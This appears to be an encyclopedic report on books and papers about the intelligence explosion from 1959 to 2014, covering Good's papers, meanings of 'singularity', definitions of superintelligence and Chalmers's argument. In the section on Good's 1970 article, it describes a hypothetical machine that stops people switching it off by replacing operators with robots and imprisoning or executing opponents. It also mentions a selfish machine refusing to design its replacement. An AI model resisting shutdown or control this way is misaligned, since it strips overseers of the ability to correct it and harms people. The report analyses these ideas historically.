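# Early Books on the Intelligence Explosion, 1988 to 2014

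## Where the idea came from and which books argued it

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that if people built a machine better than they are at designing machines, it could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and machine intelligence would rapidly rise far above any human's. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or its successor, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. The supposed end point is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Human-level AI, an earlier milestone, is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can do.

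Between 1988 and 2014, a small group of authors wrote books about the intelligence explosion hypothesis and closely related ideas. The hypothesis had already been in print for almost thirty years when the first of these books appeared, mostly in papers by Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War.

### Good's papers, 1959 to 1970

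Parts of the idea are older than Good. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), quotes a 1949 lecture in which the mathematician John von Neumann described a critical size for complexity. An automaton below that size can only produce simpler ones, while one above it can produce something more complex than itself, and the process can become "explosive". Von Neumann was thinking of self-reproducing machinery in general, whereas Turing, in 1951, wrote about machines that think. Turing expected them to overtake people soon after they got started and at some stage to take control.

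Good brought the two thoughts together at the end of a lecture that was mostly about the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to tell shapes apart. He gave the lecture at IBM's research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, on 17 December 1958, and IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Good was not very impressed by the perceptron, but on the last page of the text he turns to what a successful artificial brain would do. Once somebody has a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it can work on designing a better one, and Good says an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He predicts that machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and that people will no longer need to work. Whether the result is a utopia or the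 extermination of the human race will depend, he says, on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Earlier in the lecture, Good defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of making those changes is also a procedure, which he called type II, and a system can learn to improve that too, and so on at higher levels. He used this hierarchy to speculate about the layers of the cortex and did not connect it with the intelligence explosion. But it is close to what later authors meant by an AI that improves itself, whereas the explosion passage describes one machine designing another.

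Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described some of the steps. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times that expense would probably buy the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a further small percentage would buy that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a note, Good explains that by "explosive" he means development far faster than in any science before. The note also cites a remark he published in a statistical journal in 1951, so by his own account the idea predates the IBM lecture.

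Good also discussed some difficulties in the chapter. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. Two such machines might come into conflict, so he wanted only one, controlled by the United Nations. An editor added a bracketed note at the end saying that some problems may be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them.

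*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its name and its famous statement. Good drafted the paper in 1963 and amended it in 1964, and bibliographies date the volume to 1965 or 1966. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good defines such a machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's term is somewhat stricter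 than Bostrom's "superintelligence", since it covers every intellectual activity and Bostrom's covers virtually all domains of interest.

Good then estimates the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine. The economist Carter had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than 100,000 million pounds. Good suggests that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but concedes that the value could be negative because the human race might become redundant. He estimates that simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. He also answers the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when the usual method of making brains is so much easier. Good agrees that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical,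 but he thinks it fairly probable that whoever could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost.

All this takes up about four of the paper's fifty-eight pages. The rest is a theory of how the brain stores meaning and recalls memories, which people who quote the famous paragraph rarely mention. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that tend to fire together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that keep reverberating after an assembly has died down and help to set off the next one. In his theory, a statement's meaning for a listener lies in the subassemblies it leaves behind, because these determine what the listener is then disposed to think.

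He gives a formula for this. Take a train of thought S, a frame of mind G, and a statement H. Let P(A | S, G, H) be the probability that assembly A fires next when the person has been told H and trusts the speaker, and P(A | S, G, not-H) the probability when the person has been told that H is false. As a first approximation, the meaning of H is then the set of values of

log ( P(A | S, G, H) / P(A | S, G, not-H) )

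for every A, S and G. The negation of H gets the same values with the sign reversed, which is what one would want. Good considered comparing the first probability with the case in which the person has been told nothing, and rejected that as a measure of meaning, because the result would depend on how strongly the person already believed H.

Good argues that a machine should use meanings because they reduce the number of associations it must store. If a hundred different sentences can express each proposition, a memory that stored sentences would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 associations for every association between two propositions. He admits that the figure of a hundred is a pure guess. In his account of recall, the (log) probability that a given memory is the right one equals its initial value plus the information each clue supplies, plus corrections for the way clues interact. He suggests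 that the brain might hold the information from a clue in the subassemblies that the clue and the memory share.

Good included the neuroscience because he saw the first machine as the obstacle. He expected it to contain a very large, massively parallel artificial neural network, to learn by reward and punishment much as a child does, and to handle ordinary language very well. He declined to speculate about later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would be designing them. So the paper's argument about how to get to the first machine is long, tentative and technical, while its argument about everything that follows is very short and confident.

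In *Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers* (1970), Good returned to the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come, and proposed an association to deal with the risks. In a passage quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, he argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980.

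In the same article, Good answered the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power by describing how a machine might prevent it. The machine recommends well-paid operators, choosing older men who are not worried about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots, so that nobody is left at the switch. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. At the start it does nothing physical and only gives advice that people take. Good concluded that people must monitor the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He added that if machines replaced people and could not be conscious, theirs would be a "zombie world" with a utility of zero, which he ranked above the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery.

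Good's late change of mind is known through James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who visited Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, after Good's death. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his 2013 book, Barrat reports that Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave him a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award but that nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Writing in the third person, Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper as his words during the Cold War, and now suspects that "extinction" should replace "survival". He thinks that "we are lemmings" and that, because of international competition, people cannot prevent the machines from taking over.

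Barrat is not reliable on every detail. He has IBM asking Good to look at the perceptron in 1960, more than a year after the lecture. But here he quotes a written text at length, so little depends on anyone's memory. Good's change of view may have been smaller than it seemed to Barrat, who had counted him among the optimists until he read the note. Good had already named extermination as one of two outcomes in 1959, and in 1970 he had described a machine taking over. He kept the same mechanism throughout but changed his estimate of which outcome was likelier, and he gave a political reason for the change.

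### Three meanings of "singularity"

Good never used the word "singularity", which later became the popular label for his idea and at least two others. In a short essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a self-taught AI theorist who wrote one of the books, distinguished three schools of thought: the intelligence explosion, accelerating change, and the event horizon.

Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about machines that design better machines, while accelerating change is a claim about technology in general. Its core, in Yudkowsky's summary, is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the next few decades to bring roughly as much change as the last few will be badly wrong. In a stronger version, the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can forecast it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate. Reason (2007) described him as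 expecting exponential progress in information technology to bring about the singularity before 2050, without AIs taking over the world.

The event horizon view holds that people cannot predict what will happen after superhuman intelligence arrives. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity" with a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, published as Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He compared the future after superhuman intelligence to the inside of a black hole, which outside observers cannot see. If the new minds are as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, it is useless to ask what they will do. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz had already said in 1974 that a merely intelligent man could hardly predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device.

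One of these claims can be true while another is false. Good could still be right if chips stopped improving tomorrow, provided a machine found large gains in its own software. Technology might also accelerate for a century without any machine ever redesigning itself. The strong form of accelerating change is hard to reconcile with the event horizon, because if the curves let us see what is coming, the future is not unknowable. These writers did not always keep the claims separate, and Vinge mixes them. He opens his essay by attributing the great change to the creation of minds greater than human, which was Good's subject. He ends the abstract by asking whether people can guide events so as to survive, which is an odd question if nothing beyond the horizon is knowable.

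Yudkowsky eventually told readers to forget the word "singularity." He writes on his own site that the singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). From here on, "intelligence explosion" always has Good's meaning, and "singularity" appears mainly where an author used it.

### The books

This report covers book-length works of non-fiction, published from 1988 to 2014, whose main subject is machines surpassing human intelligence. That excludes Good's papers and Vinge's essay, as well as novels. Leaving out novels is a loss for the history because several of the arguments appeared first in fiction. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), for example, machines built to guard people from harm end up controlling every part of their lives.

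Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, is the earliest author on the list. In *Mind Children* (1988) he estimated the computing power of the human brain and extrapolated the historical growth of computers to the point where they would match it. *Robot* (1999) describes four generations of robots with minds comparable to those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. Moravec also wrote about whole brain emulation, which means running a scanned human brain as software. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) are based on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that the products of an evolutionary process, including computing, improve exponentially. His books made the timeline, a forecast of when human-level AI or superintelligence will arrive, central to the subject for many readers.

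Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) is a long design document published online. In it he asks how to make a seed AI, his term for an AI designed from the start to understand and improve its own design, friendly. A Friendly AI is one whose goals are benevolent by design and stay benevolent as it changes itself. He later disowned the work, and his website labels everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002) to build machines that learn to value human happiness. J. Storrs Hall, whose background was in nanotechnology, argued in *Beyond AI* (2007) that machines would improve themselves, but gradually and as participants in a wider economy.

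Most of the rest came out within two years. Amnon Eden and colleagues edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a volume of academic essays for and against, with replies. The economist James Miller wrote *Singularity Rising* (2012), which considers people made smarter by genetics or drugs as well as smarter machines. Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collected his introductory essays in *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (2013). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints an argument about takeoff between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, mostly from 2008 blog posts. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to superintelligence; writers call it "hard" or "fast" if it is short and "soft" or "slow" if it is long. Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) is a journalist's account based on interviews. Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter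 Than Us* (2014) is a very short introduction to the dangers.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the last book on the list. It was the first university-press monograph to focus on the intelligence explosion and the problem of controlling its result. Harvard and Oxford had already published Moravec, though people sometimes credit *Superintelligence* with bringing the subject to a university press. It also reached readers far beyond the academy. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described it as a dense meditation that had become a best-seller.

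| Author | Year | Publisher | Intended reader | Main driver of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | Harvard University Press | General, scientifically curious | Growth in computing power |
| Moravec | 1999 | Oxford University Press | General | Growth in computing power, applied to robots |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Viking | General | Exponential growth in computing |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Viking | General | Exponential growth in computing, with brain research, biotechnology and nanotechnology |
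| Yudkowsky | 2001 | Singularity Institute (online) | AI designers | Recursive self-improvement by a seed AI |
| Hibbard | 2002 | Kluwer Academic/Plenum | Scientists and interested lay readers | Learning machines and brain science |
| Hall | 2007 | Prometheus Books | General | Self-improvement at a gradual pace |
| Eden and colleagues (editors) | 2012 | Springer | Academics | Varies by chapter |
| Miller | 2012 | BenBella Books | General | Several: self-improving AI, brain emulation, enhanced humans |
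| Muehlhauser | 2013 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Newcomers to the subject | Recursive self-improvement |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky | 2013 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Readers who know the basic argument | Disputed: self-improvement in one AI (Yudkowsky), growth across the whole economy (Hanson) |
| Barrat | 2013 | Thomas Dunne Books | General | Recursive self-improvement |
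| Armstrong | 2014 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | General | The speed and easy copying of machines that match human skill |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Oxford University Press | Academics and patient general readers | Recursive self-improvement, after any of several routes to the first capable system |

Yudkowsky argues mainly from recursive self-improvement in his 2001 document and his half of the debate, as do Muehlhauser, Barrat and Bostrom in their books. Hall relies on it too, in a slow form. Moravec and Kurzweil argue mainly from growth in hardware. Both expect machines to take over their own design eventually, but as a later stage of progress that was already under way without it. Readers can test a hardware forecast against the long record of computing prices, whereas a machine that redesigns itself had no precedent when these books were written.

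These are also not fourteen independent opinions. Four of the works came from the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Armstrong and Bostrom were colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Agreement among these authors is therefore weaker evidence than the number of works suggests, and the disagreements, especially Hanson's and Hall's, deserve more attention.

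## How far above human intelligence a machine could stand

All these books assume that a mind could be much more intelligent than any person, and that "more intelligent" has a definite enough meaning to argue from. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky went through 71 definitions of intelligence collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg. He found that the 18 from dictionaries and the 35 from psychologists were "mere black boxes containing human parts", which makes them useless for judging the intelligence of something without human parts. The other 18 came from AI researchers, and Muehlhauser based his own definition on one of them.

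### The definitions compared

In *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"*, a chapter of *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser starts from Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a person can watch both and then build either. Muehlhauser sees a problem with this. If Bill Gates gave him ten billion dollars, he could achieve many more goals in many more environments, yet nobody would say that he had become more intelligent. So he divides by what the agent has to work with:

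intelligence = optimization power / resources used

In *What is Intelligence?*, Muehlhauser (2013) describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization power is the ability to achieve goals across many environments. He admits that this definition is imprecise but argues that it is good enough to work with, using self-driving cars as an example of how AI research gets by on rough definitions.

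Good and Bostrom define their thresholds by ability alone, so Good's ultraintelligent machine qualifies however many resources it uses. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and social ability among the fields as well as creativity in science. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* adopts this wording but describes "much" and "practically" as vague. Bostrom's 2014 version uses "greatly" and "virtually" instead, which are no more precise.

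Muehlhauser's definition divides by the resources used, which matters for very large machines. A machine that outperformed every scientist alive but drew twenty megawatts would use a million times as much power as a human brain, which runs on about twenty watts. It would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but quite possibly less intelligent than a person by Muehlhauser's. Bostrom's definition seems better suited to these books, because the benefits and dangers they describe depend on a machine's total capability.

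None of the definitions mentions good character. Muehlhauser and Helm cite psychological studies in which people associated intelligence with being careful and correct, and thought it unlikely to go with dishonesty or unreliability. Readers who make the same associations will expect a superintelligence to be honest, but nothing in the definitions supports that.

Bostrom also divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can also do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing people with other animals.

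According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is good at from the start. They have the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually create the others. The second claim assumes that many fast but ordinary minds could work out how to build a better kind of mind, which is much of what anyone arguing for an intelligence explosion has to establish.

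According to the same summary, the collective form can be much weaker. Someone thinking at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one person would. In the discussion that followed, a participant named PhilGoetz claimed that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, because the scientific community cannot absorb most of what it produces. He had not posted his data, and others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The organizational problem PhilGoetz described would mainly affect collectives, whereas harder problems would slow down every form of superintelligence.

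### Five advantages of machines

In *Plenty of Room Above Us*, Muehlhauser argues that human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. He calls the human level an accident of evolution, which had to work with slow neurons and skulls small enough to pass through the birth canal. He then lists five advantages a machine could have.

Speed comes first. Muehlhauser has nerve fibres carrying signals at 75 metres a second at most. Light travels at about 300 million metres a second, so

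300,000,000 / 75 = 4,000,000

and a machine can pass signals along about four million times as fast. This is the best case, since light is about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum. Bostrom's figure for the same comparison is about two million. He also has a figure of ten million, but that one compares how often the parts can switch: about two billion times a second for a processor and at most 200 for a neuron.

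The four-million figure is about the signal delay between distant parts of one mind. A nerve signal travelling at 75 metres a second takes two milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light covers 600 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be as large as a small country and still send signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does.

The machine would not necessarily think four million times as fast, because its speed of thought depends on how many steps its method takes and how much computation each step needs. A large language model, for example, performs billions of operations to produce a single word. Good expected computers to gain a million-fold advantage in pulse speed but still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel". The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) was more sceptical. He found it hard to connect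 speed as such with any advance in intelligence, arguing that pattern recognition needs efficient retrieval from a large memory and that enough parallel hardware can always supply raw speed.

Estimates based on actual AI systems are much lower. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 forecast from Situational Awareness, projects automated researchers working at about five times human speed, or about a hundred times if their operators run fewer copies. Even the higher figure is 40,000 times smaller than four million. Early writers were sometimes careless with these numbers. MIRI imagines a brain emulation running at a million times normal speed and credits it with more than 31 years of human thought every second, but that would require a speedup of about a billion. At a million times normal speed, the emulation would do less than twelve days of thinking per second.

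The next advantage, serial depth, partly follows from speed. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond, so a brain that recognizes a face in under half a second has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. It makes up for this by doing many things at once. Muehlhauser says the brain cannot rapidly perform any computation with more than a hundred sequential steps, though people do follow much longer chains of reasoning with time and a pencil. A machine could perform both short and long sequences quickly.

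The third advantage is computational resources. Engineers could build an AI the size of a building or a city, and when they can no longer shrink the circuits, they can add more. But under Muehlhauser's own definition of intelligence, extra hardware raises the resources used as well as the optimization power, so it may not make the machine more intelligent. He also notes in the earlier chapter that whales have bigger brains than people, so size alone is not enough.

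Muehlhauser's argument about rationality has dated most. He says human brains do nothing like optimal belief formation, whereas engineers can build machines from the ground up on approximations of "optimal Bayesian decision networks", which he called a leading paradigm. Such a network lists the things that might be true and how likely each makes the others, revises those probabilities as evidence arrives, and picks the action with the best expected result. Large neural networks took the lead instead. Their developers train them on enormous amounts of data, much of it human writing, rather than programming the reasoning in, and nothing guarantees that the trained network reasons as probability theory requires. Good was closer on this point half a century earlier, when he expected a very large neural network.

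The change also affects the fifth advantage, a machine's access to its own code. People can barely observe their own mental processes, let alone edit them. Muehlhauser notes that even a small trick such as the method of loci, memorizing things by placing them along an imagined route, greatly improves human memory, and he expects machines to do far more of this. He cites EURISKO, a program that had already revised its own rules of thumb. But EURISKO's rules were legible, while a neural network consists of billions of numbers whose individual meaning is mostly obscure. An engineer, or the system itself, can change any of them but usually won't know which change would help.

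Bostrom's longer list includes an advantage that has held up better, the ability to copy digital minds. Writing for Edge in 2009, he pointed out that each new copy would start with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated, as copies of neural networks do today. He also suggested there that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter even more than processing power and memory.

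### The village idiot, Einstein and the mouse

Muehlhauser writes that the difference in intelligence between a mouse and a village idiot is far larger than the difference between a village idiot and Einstein. The human range looks wide to people because they compare themselves with other people. But the village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same brain. Both can speak, make plans for next year and learn to use a tool by watching someone else, and no mouse can do all of this. If the human range is a small part of a long scale, a machine that reached the bottom of that range would need little further improvement to reach the top, and there would be no particular reason for its progress to stop there.

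This is plausible if one measures intelligence by the range of goals a creature can achieve, as Muehlhauser does. It is false on some other measures, such as ability in theoretical physics, where the mouse and the village idiot both score zero and Einstein is far above them. Machines have not always crossed the human range quickly either. The program Mac Hack beat an amateur in a chess tournament in 1967, but Deep Blue did not defeat the world champion until 1997. The comparison between the mouse, the village idiot and Einstein is therefore better evidence that intelligence above the human level is possible than that a machine would pass people quickly.

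### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The village idiot argument depends on a scale of intelligence, and a serious objection to the books is that no such scale exists. The books sometimes treat intelligence as a broad collection of abilities, including language, social skill and scientific creativity, and sometimes as a single quantity that can grow exponentially. If it is a collection, improving one ability may do nothing for the others. If it is a single quantity, something like a score on a reasoning test, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be bad at persuading people or designing computers.

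One can certainly define a single number, and Legg and Hutter did:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. MIRI says running AIXI would take more computing power than all the matter in the universe could provide. In fact, no finite computer could run it exactly.

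However, the formula does not settle which of two agents is more intelligent in any deep sense. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights. If one agent is better at chess and the other at conversation, the new weights can reverse their order. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only when one agent does at least as well as the other in every environment.

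Good's definition requires roughly that. A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity ranks above people however one weights the activities, so the concept of ultraintelligence makes sense even if there is no single scale. The objection is only slightly stronger against Bostrom's "virtually all domains". It is a more serious problem for claims about how a machine would reach that level, such as the claim that it will pass through "human level" at some moment and then keep improving at a rate set by its current intelligence. Defenders can reply that several abilities might improve at the same time, or that only the ability to design AI has to improve. Both are possible, but each needs evidence that the definition does not provide.

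Even for people, a single score may not reliably measure intelligence. IQ scores have risen by several percent a decade in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but Wilks notes wide disagreement over whether this means people have become more intelligent. He makes this point against Bostrom, who treats past gains in human intelligence as steps towards superintelligence.

### Tasks with a ceiling

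On some tasks greater intelligence stops helping. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against a competent player of noughts and crosses. More important cases involve prediction. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates the further ahead one predicts, until more computing power no longer helps. In weather forecasting, the standard example, small errors in the initial measurements grow, and each extension of the forecast may require exponentially more measurements. Lawrence concludes that if intelligent decisions depend on prediction, intelligence has a limit too.

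Sotala accepts that the limits are real but argues that people may be far from reaching them. His best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting world events that scored participants on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. In the first year the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the rest 0.37, and the best predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. The best forecasters had no special expertise on most of the questions, so much of their advantage presumably came from better thinking. This is good evidence that most people fall short of the limit when forecasting months ahead, but it doesn't cover forecasts decades ahead. An earlier study by Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who read newspapers.

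Sotala's review of research on expertise suggests that feedback sets a different kind of limit. People become experts where they get quick, clear feedback, as chess players and weather forecasters do, but often don't where feedback is slow or unclear, as with stock brokers and parole officers. A machine can play a million games of chess against itself overnight, but it would have to wait as long as anyone else to find out whether an economic policy had worked, unless it could simulate the economy well enough.

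### Uneven abilities

Machines have overtaken people at some tasks decades before others, which fits this picture of separate abilities. MIRI counts among the early successes a 1956 program that proved mathematical theorems, one of them more elegantly than Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had. A machine beat the world chess champion 41 years later, and IBM's Watson beat the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* only in 2011.

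Muehlhauser's institute, MIRI, considers a machine more intelligent than humans only if it achieves goals more effectively than people do, and in a wider range of environments, including social ones. Watson could win at one task, but Muehlhauser remarks in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* that it would be helpless if dropped in a lake or expected to find its own electricity.

A machine could fall short of that standard and still set off Good's explosion, because his argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines.

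## The argument that machines could improve themselves repeatedly

Good's argument for the intelligence explosion takes up two sentences. Written out in full, with two steps that he left unstated, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at designing machines.
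4. People will have designed the first ultraintelligent machine. (Unstated.)
5. So that machine could design an even better machine.
6. The better machine could do the same in turn, and so could each of its successors. (Unstated.)
7. So there would unquestionably be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from the word "all" in Good's definition. Good defines the machine as better than people at everything, which includes designing machines, so anyone who accepts that a machine could meet the definition has to accept the step. But the argument does not show that people can build such a machine.

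The phrase "even better" is less secure. Good compares the machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of researchers and engineers will have contributed to its design over decades. The machine could outclass each of them individually without matching what they did together, so it might not be able to improve on their work. A commenter on Yudkowsky's blog post *Recursion, Magic* raised much the same problem, asking whether an AI would need the intelligence of one AI researcher or of all of them combined. Running many copies of the machine is the obvious solution, but then the argument depends on having enough computers as well as on intelligence.

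When Good says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, he assumes that the improvements do not shrink to nothing and that each machine actually does the designing it is capable of. He argues for neither assumption in this passage, although he had worried in 1962 that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say exactly where it fails. He calls a machine at least as intelligent as an average person "AI", and one more intelligent than the most intelligent person "AI+". "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. His argument is:

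1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is cautious by the standards of these books. He also qualifies every line with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. He does not define defeaters as anything that would prevent an intelligence explosion, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

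Chalmers has two main arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Chalmers supports the step to AI+ by arguing that people will probably create AI by what he calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because people cannot get more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks that machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible, and that brain emulations would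 at least help people find an extendible method.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. Call the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator AI₁, and its creator AI₀. If AI₁ is better at design in proportion to its extra intelligence, it can create an AI₂ that is ahead of it by at least the same ratio, and so on. Suppose the ratio is 1.1 and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence. The number of generations required is then

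log 100 / log 1.1 ≈ 48.3

so the forty-ninth machine would be superintelligent.

Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis: greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is false, an endless series of improvements may add up to very little. He gives the example of a 10 percent gain followed by one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. These gains never stop, but

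1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and no machine in the series is ever more than about 21 percent above the starting point.

The thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, over a hundred generations or so. It also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits it to scales that fit people's intuitive judgments of intelligence reasonably well.

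Chalmers also offers a version for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. This version requires only a specific ability that amplifies itself, such as programming. Chalmers assumes that people can create a machine with δ times their own ability, where δ is greater than 1. He also assumes that, in the systems that follow, an increase in a system's ability brings at least a proportionate increase in the most ability it could give to a system it created. The first machine can then create one with at least δ² times people's ability, and the nth machine can have at least δⁿ times as much.

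An explosion in programming ability would matter much less if no other ability improved. So Chalmers adds that large enough increases in G must produce increases in other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning. The connection can be indirect. He suggests that better designers may be better at creating happy systems, even if they are not happier themselves. This version of the argument answers the objection that no scale of intelligence exists, but it replaces one general assumption with several specific ones, each of which needs its own evidence.

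### The obstacles he considered

Chalmers sorts the ways an explosion might fail to happen into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles.

A structural obstacle would mean that no ability amplifies itself for long. One possibility is that people are already near the highest possible intelligence, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop there. Another is that people can't create anything more intelligent than themselves, which he answers with his earlier arguments for AI and AI+. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. For example, Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

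The Turing example is not very strong evidence for the proportionality thesis. It suggests that returns to intelligence are high within the human range, but the thesis is about intelligence far above that range, after machines have already made the easier discoveries. Chalmers adds that even with diminishing returns, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

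A correlation obstacle would mean that the self-amplifying ability does not bring other important abilities with it. A machine might become extraordinarily good at programming but remain poor at science or making peace. Chalmers calls it an open question whether such an obstacle exists, but he suspects that enough abilities are correlated to make any explosion interesting.

Chalmers calls the defeaters "manifestation obstacles". Some are situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might ban it, or the machines might not want successors. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. He doubts that a ban would last indefinitely. When he discussed the subject at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try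 to prevent AI+, for fear that another country would build it first. He also considers the reply that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating better machines would be enough for an explosion. He says this is probably right if such a machine came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to stop one that came later.

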